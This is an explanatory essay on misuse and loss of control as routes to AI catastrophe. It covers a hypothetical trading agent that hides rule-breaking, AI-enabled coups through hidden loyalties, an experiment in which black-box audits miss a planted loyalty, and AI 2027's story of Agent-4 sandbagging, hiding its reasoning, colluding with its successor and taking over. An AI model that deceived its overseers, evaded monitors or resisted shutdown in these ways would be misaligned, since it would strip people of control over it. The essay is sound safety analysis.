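# Misuse and Loss of Control as the Two Routes to AI Catastrophe, and What They Leave Out

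## The two routes and four questions for testing them

Discussions of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) often name two routes to disaster. The first is misuse, in which people use AI systems to dominate or destroy other people. The second is loss of control, in which the people who built or run an AI system lose control of it. A catastrophe here means harm on the scale of mass death, or a lasting loss of most people's power over their own future.

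In the misuse route, a terrorist group with no trained biologist could get step-by-step instructions from an AI system for growing and spreading a pathogen, then release it in an airport months later.

In a hypothetical example of the other route, loss of control, a company puts an AI system in charge of its computers, and the system copies itself to outside machines so that nobody can interrupt its work. Engineers shut down some of the copies but cannot find the rest.

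The worry that AI systems will escape human control comes largely from how developers make them. Programmers write ordinary software instruction by instruction. The UK government explained in an October 2023 discussion paper that the developer of an advanced AI model specifies only a learning process, which produces hundreds of billions of numbers that do not map neatly onto concepts a person could understand. Developers can therefore observe what the model does while understanding little of why it does it.

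### What the terms mean

Misuse means a person intentionally uses an AI system to cause harm. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which catalogues the risks named in research on AI ethics and AI safety, defines "malicious use" in almost the same words. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) use a narrower definition in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a safety plan from Google DeepMind. They count harm as misuse only where the user acts against the developer's intent. This definition suits a company trying to stop its customers from misusing its product, but it excludes cases where a developer uses its own system to harm the public.

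Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Loss of control means that AI systems act in ways that the people responsible for them do not want and cannot stop or correct. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. Shah and colleagues count it as misalignment when a chatbot praises whatever argument its user claims to like, a habit it may have picked up because human raters rewarded agreement. The developer can still retrain such a chatbot or take it offline, so control has not been lost. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, argue that "pure malfunctions", faults with no unintended aim behind them, could trigger a loss of control even if alignment were solved.

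How much control people must lose, and for how long, is unsettled. Stix and colleagues compared definitions from governments and researchers and found no consensus. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report* also requires "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues apply both definitions to a coding system that wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The case arguably meets the European definition, since the user could not reliably direct the system, but it does not meet the report's, because people regained control without difficulty. The words "cannot stop or correct" exclude a fault that somebody can end with a keystroke, but they do not require the loss of control to be permanent.

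### From "accident" to "loss of control"

The division into two routes is older than its current wording. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a report by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, already paired intentional misuse with catastrophic accidents. Karnofsky (2016), writing for the same foundation in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, recommended a research paper of that name and described its five technical problems as relevant to "accident risk". Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, divided the risks differently, separating misalignment from "strategic" risks, which depend on how influential actors respond to advanced AI.

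By 2019, dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents was "a prevailing approach in the field", according to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They described misuse as people using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious motives, and accidents as harm from AI systems behaving in unintended ways. Their typical accident was a self-driving car that misunderstands its surroundings and crashes. The remedies for misuse were limits on publishing dangerous research, while those for accidents were systems that are more robust and easier to interpret. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this division missed structural risk, which comes from incentives and interactions among many actors and can't be traced to one actor's fault.

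In November 2023 the British government brought ministers, companies and researchers to Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a guidance document the government issued beforehand, named two categories of risk as the focus. "Misuse risks" included AI helping a bad actor mount a biological or cyber attack. "Loss of control risks" were those that might come from advanced systems that people would want to be "aligned with our values and intentions".

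Replacing "accident" with "loss of control" as the second term made the pair narrower. An accident is any unintended behaviour, including a car misreading the road, but nobody would describe the resulting crash as humanity losing control of an advanced system. The original pair came fairly close to covering every failure of a single system, but the new one leaves out ordinary error. The guidance itself uses the older, wider division a few paragraphs earlier, where it describes harms from AI as "deliberate or accidental".

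The organisers were choosing an agenda for a two-day meeting and did not claim to have mapped every danger. They left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to other forums. They also aimed to combat misuse "by non-state actors", which leaves out governments that use AI against their own people.

The meeting treated the two risks as at different stages. According to the roundtable summaries published as the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the misuse group judged that the best models of the day already made attacks slightly easier for unsophisticated actors. The loss of control group found the systems of 2023 relatively easy to control, but was unsure whether anyone would ever build a system that substantially evaded human oversight. It thought there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat. Other roundtables discussed sudden leaps in capability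 and the effects of AI on society, but officials afterwards repeated the first two risks. In *What does the future of AI look like?*, Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the Summit, named misuse and loss of control as the two areas of biggest potential risk.

### What the pair covers

A set of categories is exhaustive if every case falls into at least one of them, and exclusive if no case falls into more than one. The surest way to get both is to ask a yes-or-no question. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, takes this method from the fault trees that safety engineers draw. Each fork tests a condition, and if the branches at every fork include all possible answers, the endpoints include all possible failures.

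Covering every harm is easy, however. Critch and Russell imagine dividing AI harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number. Every harm would fit into one of the two categories, but the division would be uninformative. In their view, a taxonomy is useful only to the extent that it reveals new risks or points to helpful interventions.

Every case of harm can be sorted by whether some person intended it, but the cases that no person intended vary widely. They include an AI that deceives its developers for months to gain access to a weapons laboratory, and a nurse's typing error that an AI system turns into a fatal dose. These two cases have little else in common, and a precaution against one may do nothing about the other.

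"People use AI to dominate" and "an AI resists control" work differently. Each is a positive description of a culprit with a will, human in one case and artificial in the other. Neither is the negation of the other, so both can be false and both can be true. That gives four combinations:

| People use AI to dominate or destroy | An AI resists control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A gang has a chatbot write software for extortion, and the chatbot does as the gang asks |
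| No | Yes | A system copies itself to outside machines to avoid a shutdown |
| Yes | Yes | An attacker gives a system the goal of preserving itself, and then nobody can switch it off |
| No | No | A hospital system misreads a decimal point and orders fatal doses |

A 2023 UK government discussion paper describes the case where both are true. An AI system might act to reduce human control because a bad actor instructed it to. Shah and colleagues describe a variant in which a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. They add that their areas of risk are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive".

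Most people who classify AI risks have made a similar concession. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review and database of published classifications, found that many comprehensive schemes allow a risk to belong to several categories, while many short ones omit some risks. In their textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), Grey and Segerie expect most real risks to combine several causes.

Overlap between the categories does little damage in practice. When a case is both misuse and misalignment, Shah and colleagues advise using the precautions for each. A gap is worse, because a planner who believes the categories cover everything will not prepare for cases outside them.

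### The four questions

A word like "misuse" makes a claim about somebody's intention, and it tends to bring along assumptions about what the machine did and what would have helped. Four separate questions keep these apart:

1. Did any person intend the harm?
2. Did the AI act against what its developer or user wanted, and did it know?
3. Could the people responsible have stopped it once it began?
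4. What single change would have prevented it?

Question 1 includes the word "any" because when several AI systems with different makers interact, the makers may not share one intention. Critch and Russell fault an earlier taxonomy, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for presuming that the creators of an AI system do share one. Intending harm also means more than expecting it. A company that foresees widespread damage from its product and sells it anyway has not aimed at the damage, so the answer to question 1 is no, however badly the company has behaved. Critch and Russell put such conduct in its own category, "willful indifference", separate from the deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

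Part of Question 2 is hard to answer because it is not obvious what it means for a machine to know something. Shah and colleagues ask whether the reason for the harmful output lay inside the system or its training, where the system could in principle predict it, or in surroundings that the system had no information about. For example, if an AI tells a joke about death to a user at a funeral, the joke is a mistake if nobody told the AI about the funeral. The system "knows" the reason in their sense if researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to pick it out, even if the system cannot put the reason into words.

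This is a very broad notion of knowledge. It includes learned prejudices, and even a stock-trading system whose training has led it to "honestly believe" that its fraud is legitimate. A stricter reader will want evidence that the system was given the relevant instruction or fact and acted against it. The question also needs to specify whose wishes "wanted" refers to, because in most misuse the AI does what its user wants and its developer forbids.

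Question 3 separates a misaligned system from an uncontrolled one. According to the UK government, people can lose the power to stop a system in two ways. They may hand over decisions until taking them back is too hard, or the system may work to increase its own influence. People can therefore lose that power even if the system never resists.

Question 4 applies Critch and Russell's test of usefulness to a single case, and the answer depends on how far back one looks. Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticize discussions of misuse and accident for usually stopping at the last step before the harm. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared a jumpy car would look bad beside its competitors.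 Leaving the braking on was therefore a better answer than improving the vision system, though it doesn't address the pressure on the engineers. Sometimes no single change would have been enough, which is characteristic of a structural risk.

### A worked example: the empty account

Suppose a small investment firm lets an AI agent manage £2 million. An AI agent is a system that uses tools to take a series of actions toward a goal, with little human direction. The firm has instructed the agent not to spend more than £20,000 on shares in any one company. One morning the partners find the account empty.

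If an employee lifted the limit and told the agent to buy worthless shares from his cousin, this is a case of misuse. A person intended the harm, and the agent obeyed its user against the wishes of the firm. It could have known about the fraud only if something it could read revealed it. The partners could have frozen the account at any point if they had looked. A rule that two people must approve any change to the limit would have prevented the theft.

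Or perhaps the agent's training rewarded profit and never penalised concealment, and it now breaks the limit whenever the firm's compliance log is off. It stakes everything on one company and loses. No person intended that. The agent acted against its instructions, and its keeping to the limit whenever the log was on is good evidence that it knew. If the partners could have stopped the trades by calling the broker, the agent was misaligned but still under control. If it had already moved the money to brokers they had never heard of, they had lost control of it, on a small scale. Training that penalised concealment might have prevented either outcome.

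A more mundane failure could also start with the supplier of share prices switching overnight from pence to pounds without telling anyone. The agent mistakes a £4 share for a 4p share and orders 500,000 of them, expecting to spend £20,000. It spends £2 million, and the firm can sell the shares only at a loss. Nobody intended this, and the agent didn't know it was breaking its limit, although a more careful agent would have questioned an apparent overnight fall of 99 per cent. Anyone watching could have cancelled the order, and a check that rejects absurd prices would have prevented it.

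The pricing error belongs to neither route, although it empties the account just as the fraud and the concealed bet do. The answer to question 1 is "no" both for the pricing error and for the agent that hid its trades, but the two cases have almost nothing else in common. The remedies overlap more than the causes do. A daily spending cap that the bank enforces, and that neither the employee nor the agent can change, would have kept the loss small in all three cases.

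## A coup carried out with AI

In a human takeover, the most ambitious form of misuse, one person or a small group uses AI to seize lasting power over a country or the world. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe how this might happen. They worry less about terrorists than about heads of state, senior military officers and the people who run AI companies, and they think even an established democracy could fall. The AI systems they have in mind would outdo the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and would control robots that could replace soldiers. No such systems existed in April 2025, when the research organisation Forethought published the report.

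### Why coups have needed people

In an interview with Daniel Filan on episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, Davidson described two ways to overthrow a government without AI. In a military coup, officers send troops to occupy important buildings and announce over the radio that they are in charge. In an executive coup, a leader who already holds office fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists until nobody can check him. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades but was considered authoritarian by many observers by 2020.

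A tenth of the army may be enough to carry out a military coup if the other soldiers don't know what their comrades think. Davidson relies on *Seizing Power*, in which Naunihal Singh explains such coups as contests over expectations. Soldiers don't want to shoot one another, so each unit tries to end up on the winning side, and the plotters try to convince every unit that the others have already joined. One common trick is to call the senior generals together and announce that everyone in the room supports the coup, expecting that nobody will object.

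Still, the plotters have to find that tenth, and anyone they approach may refuse or report them. Once in power, they need many more people to cooperate. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so much of society was unhappy with its rule. Davidson and colleagues argue that this dependence spreads power through a society, since even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can all refuse to cooperate.

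AI systems could end the dependence by doing the same work. Davidson and colleagues use a forecast that by 2030 the largest AI company will have chips capable of about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for a human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI systems used computing power as efficiently as brains do, the company could run between a million (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³) of them at once. This is a very rough estimate, since the upper figure is ten thousand times the lower. A coup by force also needs physical machines, because software alone can't guard a parliament building. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour to run in 2025, and that mass production could bring this below $1.

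### Three risk factors

An AI workforce threatens a government only if the wrong people control it. Davidson and colleagues identify three ways that could come about.

The simplest way is for AI systems to be openly loyal to the head of an institution. Loyalty here means only that a system reliably does what one person wants. In one of the report's illustrations, an army replaces soldiers with robots during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but never settle the hard question of which comes first, so the robots will carry out some illegal orders. Nobody in this example has planned a coup. The head of state wanted obedient forces, and the army wanted them quickly.

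Deciding when a machine should refuse a leader's orders is hard because leaders have legitimate authority, and it is unclear what the machine should do when a president and a court disagree about the law. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that the US Constitution clearly aims to limit the president's control of the army, but he was not confident that its text would forbid a robot army that answers to the president alone.

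An AI system can also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the company or army that uses it while working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues distinguish this from a backdoor, which makes a system misbehave in a fixed way when it receives a particular input. A system with a hidden loyalty would use whatever opportunities came up. In April 2025 they thought it would be very hard to plant one in a prominent system without anyone noticing, because it would take a lot of technical work and the known examples of AI deception were easy to discover.

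That would change if AI systems took over the engineers' work. A chief executive could order AI systems loyal to him to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation. Each generation would then build it into the next, until one was running military equipment.

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest systems. If many groups had them, each could keep the others in check. Davidson and colleagues expect the number of leading developers to shrink as costs rise, and they think a government might merge those that are left. One developer's lead could also grow very quickly. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI systems take over AI research. A competitor four months behind would then be as far behind as GPT-2 was behind ChatGPT. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that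 the most expensive models came from four groups before 2020 and from more than twenty after 2020, but they find the reasons to expect concentration stronger.

Access can also narrow inside a company. Developers keep their most dangerous models from the public, and may keep them from most employees, so that terrorists and foreign spies can't get them. A chief executive can demand an exemption, and the precaution against terrorists and spies then makes a coup easier. This is why Davidson and colleagues would rather share dangerous systems among several trusted bodies than leave them with one.

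### Dr Reeves and Project Prometheus

All three factors appear in the report's short story about an official named Nathan Reeves. In 2030 the US government merges advanced AI development into a single programme, Project Prometheus, and gives Reeves very broad authority over it. This would require the government to combine companies that now compete and trust one person with the result. The idea has had support from a congressional commission, which called for a Manhattan Project for AI in 2024. Congress could prevent the coup at this point by keeping several developers in business, or by giving legislative committees and the courts power over the project.

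Reeves's staff develop a system that can improve itself, and he gradually replaces them with AI systems that answer only to him. This requires systems that can do the research without people. Davidson and colleagues propose that separate human teams should control separate stages of development even when AI could do all the work. Somebody would have to impose that rule early, because the researchers lose their bargaining power once Reeves can do without them.

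Reeves fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons, but he does not yet want to rule. He consults an AI adviser that only he can use, and it recommends making all future systems secretly loyal to him. This step requires an adviser that will help deceive the government, so either its developers never trained it to refuse or Reeves has a version without that training. Other officials could raise the alarm if they had access to the adviser or to records of its use. The developers could also have configured the adviser to alert outsiders when anyone asks for help with a coup.

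The AI workforce plants the loyalty, and each generation passes it to the next. The loyalty has to survive every later round of training and escape detection in every outside test. In the story it does, because Prometheus is so far ahead that nobody else can examine its work properly. On AXRP, Davidson suggested that developers store a copy of each model securely, outside their control. Testers could re-examine the copy years later with better methods, so a conspirator could never be certain of staying undetected.

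The armed forces, unaware of this, buy drones, tanks and communication networks that run on Reeves's systems. The plot works only if they depend on Prometheus for most of their equipment. They could guard against it by buying from several suppliers whose AI comes from different developers, and by fitting each weapon with a remote off switch that works without the AI.

Then the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power. Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House, the generals find they can't override him, and he declares himself head of state. The story stops there, but Reeves would still need the remaining human soldiers to stay in their barracks and the rest of the country to accept him. A general strike would be less effective than in the past, because his AI systems could do the strikers' jobs.

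Almost any one of these precautions might have stopped Reeves, but the plot is less fragile than that suggests because its steps are not independent. When the government merges the developers at the start, it also removes the rivals who could have audited Reeves's models and the suppliers who could have equipped the army differently. Speaking to AXRP, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, a figure he called "very made up". He imagined two uncertain steps, each with a 40 per cent chance, which together give 16 per cent. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, since a president and a company head have separate routes to power.

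As commander-in-chief, a president can openly demand that military robots obey him, so he doesn't need them to have a hidden loyalty. He also doesn't need a brilliant adviser to think of this. Davidson believes the demand could be enough by itself for a coup. This route has fewer technical steps that could go wrong, but it happens in public, where courts, legislators and voters can fight it.

### Making a coup need many people again

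Many proposed safeguards would make leaders depend on other people again. Under one proposal, a general could direct a large robot force only through human subordinates, each in charge of a small group of machines. Under another, several people would have to approve any order to a large group of robots. Davidson and colleagues also suggest, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave domestic uprisings to human soldiers.

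Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to publish rules for how their models behave. The models would have to obey the law and refuse to help anyone plant a hidden loyalty. Testers would check the company's defences by trying to plant one and to get hold of a model with no safeguards. Such rules are hard to write because honest safety researchers also train deceptive models to study them. Davidson and colleagues suggest that companies could allow this work but record and review it, and require more people to approve experiments that use a lot of computing power.

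How widely to share an AI system depends on what it can do. Davidson and colleagues would give most people access to AI that advises on political strategy, since it is dangerous mainly when only one side has it. They would give AI that finds security flaws first to those who protect critical computers. They would keep military AI within government, overseen by more than one body.

They are wary of a single national project like Prometheus, but admit it could reduce the pressure to race and make models harder to steal. Davidson told AXRP that a carefully designed central project might be safer than the situation in 2025, when few rules constrained either companies or the president. He thought several regulated projects would be safer still.

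Somebody also has to decide what the law requires when it is unclear. If every AI system deferred to a court or committee, that body could stage a coup itself, and in the scenario *AI 2027* a small committee ends up with power. Filan had the opposite worry, that AI systems might enforce the law too well and prevent illegal breakaways like the one from Britain that created the United States. Once AI systems run the army and the civil service, their training will largely determine which side they take in a constitutional crisis. Davidson agreed that this was a real problem and suggested that AI systems could follow their best prediction of how Supreme Court judges would rule in good faith.

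A powerful leader could remove any of these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues accept this, but reply that some are hard for a leader to remove alone, such as contract terms that a company enforces through its software. They also expect many leaders to consider a coup only if they see a clear opportunity.

### An AI that obeys one person

Reeves's coup is misuse, but it would look like an AI out of control to the generals outside the White House. The four questions help explain why. Reeves intended the takeover. The robots did what Reeves wanted and knowingly deceived the government that owned them and the army that used them. Reeves could have called them off at any moment, but nobody else could. The best single precaution would have been keeping a second developer of similar strength, which could have audited Reeves's models and supplied the army with other machines.

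Whether this counts as a loss of control depends on who was responsible for the systems. Reeves and the generals who deployed them were both responsible, so the same event is misuse by Reeves and a loss of control for the army.

AI safety researchers have long worried that a system could pick up its own aims in training and hide them until it can act on them, which they call scheming or deceptive alignment. Such a system would behave much like one of Reeves's, passing its tests, waiting, and then ignoring an order to stop. But its aims would be unintended, and nobody could call it off. Davidson expects systems with deliberately planted aims to become possible first. A scheming system has to work out alone how to pass tests it has never seen, whereas a conspirator can have many AI researchers coach a system through them.

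The conspirator might be fooled too. Suppose Reeves's systems have aims of their own and only pretend to be loyal to him. Once his coup succeeds, they push him aside, and the human takeover becomes an AI takeover, in which AI systems hold power for their own purposes.

Filan hoped that this prospect would deter company heads, who have comfortable lives and might not accept even a one-in-twenty chance of disaster. Davidson was not convinced, because a company could keep some tests private and never train the model to pass them, which would give its leaders grounds for trusting the model. He added that leaders who were already willing to release the model despite some risk might see little extra danger in making it loyal to themselves. He conceded that a coup would require deploying the model in the army faster than a worried company would like.

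### Experiments on hidden loyalties

In May 2026, Lamerton and Roger reported a small-scale test of whether auditors could find a hidden loyalty in a language model (*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*). They trained freely available models of three sizes to favour a particular politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. In other conversations, they behaved like ordinary assistants.

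In new conversations of the right kind, the loyalty appeared about 70 per cent of the time at all three sizes. When Lamerton and Roger substituted a different politician, it appeared in at most 1 per cent of conversations.

They then ran black-box audits, prompting the models and reading the output without looking at their internal workings. Auditors found nothing when they knew only that the model might have a hidden loyalty, or when they also knew what kind of conversation would set it off. Knowing the politician's name helped a little, but the most successful technique exposed the loyalty in only 17 per cent of attempts on one of the models, and most techniques did much worse. An automated auditor that held its own conversations with the models could not reliably tell them from untrained ones unless it knew both the name and the kind of conversation, and even then the results were noisy.

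Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate samples of the data for how worrying they looked. When one training example in eight was part of the attack, five of the seven samples with the highest rating were attack examples. When one in thirty-two was, one of the three samples with the highest rating was an attack example. These numbers are small, but finding one attack example is enough to start an investigation.

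The experiments were much simpler than Reeves's plot. The models gave bad advice in conversation, but they did not have to make long-term plans or pass their loyalty on to successors. Their loyalty was also inconsistent, especially when the automated auditor led the conversation. Lamerton and Roger did not try looking inside the models, a method other researchers have used to detect simpler hidden behaviours. However, they warn that a more sophisticated attacker might disguise the training data.

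An outsider can question a model without much help from its developer, but that kind of audit failed. Reading the training data worked, but in the story Reeves controls the data, so an auditor would need a legal right to see it and some assurance that Reeves had not deleted the incriminating part.

### Would it work?

States may be much harder to seize than the Reeves story suggests. Davidson raised this objection in detail himself on AXRP. A real automated army would have hundreds of specialised systems in different kinds of equipment, rather than identical robots running a single model, and a plotter would need to control enough of them. Contractors would review the designs, and military security staff already look out for foreign spies who might tamper with them. Davidson does not know whether a company could overcome these obstacles, but he counts them as a reason for hope.

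His partial answer is that a plotter doesn't need the whole army. If 10 per cent of the machines obey the plotter and the other 90 per cent do nothing during a constitutional crisis, the 10 per cent may be enough. Singh made this argument about human armies, and it may not apply to robots. Human soldiers stand aside because they are afraid of ending up on the losing side. Developers could train robots to defend the lawful government whatever they hear on the radio, which would make them harder to bluff than human soldiers. But the developers would have to choose this in advance, and they may think it safer to build robots that do nothing when the law is unclear.

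Rivals would have AI too, and Filan asked why they would not use it to stop the plotters. Davidson thinks that having even two strong developers would remove much of the danger of a company coup. Each could audit the other's models, and a robot that ran on one company's AI could have a shutdown system that ran on the other's. There was more than one such developer when the report came out. Davidson and colleagues note that by April 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each held the top score on a demanding science test. Rival AI is less useful against a president, because his opponents can get excellent advice from it but can't install it in government-owned robots.

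AI systems might also refuse to take part, as soldiers and officials have often done. Davidson and colleagues propose training them to refuse, but they have no test showing that a model would refuse in a real coup. A model given one small task may be unable to tell that the task is part of a coup, and its user can lie to it about who is breaking the law. Companies also train versions for internal research to help with any request, however dangerous.

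Above all, a model's refusals depend on whoever trains it. Reeves trains his own models, so he can choose what they refuse. A general who plans a coup has to work with soldiers whose scruples he did not choose. A president who buys AI systems from an honest company would be in a similar position, because the company could train them to refuse him.

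## The two endings of AI 2027

A company that trains its models to refuse a president's illegal orders assumes that it can control what its models do. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional American developer called OpenBrain lacks that control. OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research. By September 2027 its newest model, Agent-4, is better at that research than any person and is secretly working against the company. The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, AI systems kill nearly everyone. In the other, people bring the AI under control, and a small committee of executives and officials controls the most powerful technology in the world.

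### How an AI could acquire aims nobody chose

A document called the Spec lists the goals and rules that OpenBrain's models should follow. The company can't write these into a model directly, so it trains the model to predict an enormous amount of text, then to answer requests helpfully, and then to succeed at long, difficult tasks.

This training rewards whatever the graders can check. A grader can run a program to see whether it works. On a vaguer question, the grader may only be able to tell whether an answer looks right, so a convincing lie is rewarded as much as the truth. Early in its training, Agent-4's predecessor, Agent-3, sometimes invents experimental data. It does this less as training goes on, and the researchers can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying.

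Rewarding success can also weaken rules the model learned earlier. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a model that starts out helpful, harmless and honest, then comes to treat lying as acceptable when a task requires it. The model may start gathering resources to help users and end up doing so for its own sake. Agent-4 ends up liking success at its tasks and progress in AI, and it treats the rest of the Spec the way a profit-minded chief executive treats regulations. "Liking" is shorthand, since the story works just as well if Agent-4 only behaves as if it likes these things.

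OpenBrain can see, copy and change every number in Agent-4's network, but none of them is labelled "honesty" or "ambition", so the company cannot look up what Agent-4 is trying to do. This is what people mean when they call such a system inscrutable. Its developers have to study it as a psychologist studies a patient, by watching what it does in different situations.

A model can behave well without having reliably learned the Spec. In the scenario's footnotes, Kokotajlo and Lifland list some explanations for good behaviour that a company can't rule out. The model may be following the Spec for now because that helps it achieve something else. It may be trying only to appear to follow the Spec. Or it may have learned the Spec properly but only for familiar situations, and will act differently in unfamiliar ones.

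Developers can partly see how their models reason. The models of 2025 wrote out their reasoning in English before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought. OpenBrain gives this up in March 2027 because thinking in English is slow. A model that picks each word from a vocabulary of 100,000 passes on about 16.6 bits of information per word (log₂ 100,000), roughly as much as a single number inside the network. Its full internal state contains thousands of such numbers. OpenBrain lets its models pass that state straight back to themselves, which can carry over a thousand times more information, but people can't read it. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this "neuralese" and knew of no leading company using it in its best models in April 2025. They concede that if the systems that automate AI research still reason in mostly honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and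 the outlook will be better.

Strange aims can be dangerous because power helps with almost any aim, and a system can't achieve much after somebody switches it off. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, illustrates this with two people, one who wants everything to be red and one who wants everything to be a cube. They could agree on a world of red cubes, but if both projects need a lot of energy, they will still fight over it. In the scenario, individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down, since it happens to them constantly, but the collection as a whole tries to preserve itself and grow, much as companies and bureaucracies do.

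Agent-4 is also capable enough to have a chance of gaining power. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about fifty times human speed, so each copy does about a year's work every week. The copies don't try to escape to outside computers, because as long as Agent-4 appears obedient, OpenBrain will let it design the next model, which is a better route to power than hiding on a stolen server.

### The race ending

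People have made several of the important decisions by the time Agent-4 appears. OpenBrain's executives kept an earlier model, Agent-2, for internal research instead of releasing it, after the safety team found that it might be able to survive on its own if it escaped. Chinese spies stole it anyway, which made officials in Washington less willing to slow down. The company then adopted neuralese, left most of the supervision of Agent-4 to the less capable Agent-3, and put Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity.

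When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research, as though they had been doing it badly on purpose. Probes also suggest that Agent-4 is thinking about deception and takeover during unrelated work, but the probes sometimes give false alarms. After an employee leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 when DeepCent, the leading Chinese developer, is only two months behind.

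In this ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain lightly retrains Agent-4, the warning signs disappear, and the leadership takes this as success. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 solely to make the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally in November 2027. Of the older models that monitor it, only Agent-4 can keep up, and it sides with Agent-5.

The committee gives Agent-5 more freedom because it promises a decisive lead over China. China's leader is frightened enough by his own scientists' case for misalignment to offer large concessions in return for a pause, but the US president turns him down because America is winning. Senior officials soon consult Agent-5 for hours a day. Agent-5 could try an open coup, but people might still manage to shut it down, so it works through lobbying, favours and good advice. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the plot would be plausible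 even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. They think December 2027 was probably the last month in which people could have regained control.

In 2028 Agent-5 persuades American generals that China is building terrifying weapons, while a Chinese AI makes the same argument about America in Beijing. Both armies hand over more decisions to machines. By the end of the year, new AI-run factories are producing a million robots a month. In 2029 the two AIs propose a peace treaty under which a new system, Consensus-1, will replace them and serve both countries, but it actually serves the two AIs. By 2030 its factories need the land people live on, and it releases biological weapons in major cities.

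No person in this story intends the deaths. Agent-4 deliberately violates the Spec, and people could have stopped it until about the end of 2027. A different committee vote would most obviously have prevented the disaster, but keeping the models' reasoning in English would have helped earlier, since the staff could have read Agent-4's plans. Competition with a rival two months behind also influences nearly every decision, so the ending is partly an example of structural risk as well as loss of control.

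### The slowdown ending

In the second ending, two committee members change their votes, and the committee decides 6–4 that OpenBrain should slow down. The company locks the memory that the copies of Agent-4 share, so half a million copies have to send each other messages in English. It also brings in several dozen outside experts, which gives it five times as much expertise as before. They isolate saved versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask each one the same questions about its research. The answers contradict each other. Agent-4 turns out to have largely worked out how to read the inside of a neural network, and to have hidden its findings so that it could shape its successor.

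OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and trains a replacement, Safer-1, that reasons in English. Safer-1 speeds up AI research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, because its training was largely the same, but it can't plot much without someone seeing it in its written reasoning. The researchers use that reasoning to find where training has gone wrong, try again many times, and by January 2028 have a model, Safer-2, that follows the Spec.

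The delay shrinks OpenBrain's lead over China. To protect the rest, the president uses emergency industrial powers to shut down the projects of OpenBrain's five closest American competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing from 20 per cent to 50. The executives of those companies get places in the new power structure. The Oversight Committee now has between ten and twenty members, including the president, with roughly half from industry and half from government. Only the full committee can change the Spec.

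Some of these people fantasise about taking over the world, though they don't put it that way to themselves. An executive thinks he must act before the president makes the AI loyal to himself, while the president thinks that nobody elected the executive.

This danger grows because the technical problem has been solved. Nobody on the committee could have relied on Agent-4 to carry out a coup, because it had its own aims. Safer-4, which is far more capable than any person by April 2028, does what the committee tells it, so it is urgent to settle who may give it orders.

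Readable reasoning offers some protection here too. It would expose a secret loyalty that an executive had planted as well as the AI's own schemes, which is one reason nobody plants one. Committee members can also read one another's conversations with the AI, so no member can use it to plot against the others. Neither measure stops the committee from acting together against everyone else.

In the 2028 election the committee gives both major parties the same access to AI, partly on principle and partly because a member might go to the press if it didn't. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't expect this restraint to last indefinitely. If the committee is divided, its more democratic members could bring in Congress, and control might spread from there to the public. But members with crimes to hide may fear an honest investigation, and they would be more tempted to seize power because an AI could plan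 it with almost no risk to them. Kokotajlo and colleagues find both outcomes plausible, and think the struggle would probably be over in 2028, before most people knew about it.

The happier ending also has victims. DeepCent-2, the Chinese model, is misaligned and secretly offers to betray its own government. Safer-4, the American model, agrees to share the resources of space with it and reports the deal truthfully to the White House, while DeepCent-2 gives the Chinese leaders a false account. In 2030 the AIs help protesters overthrow the Chinese government in a bloodless coup. Elections follow, and most countries join a world government that the United States effectively controls. The deposed leaders would have good reason to call this a human takeover.

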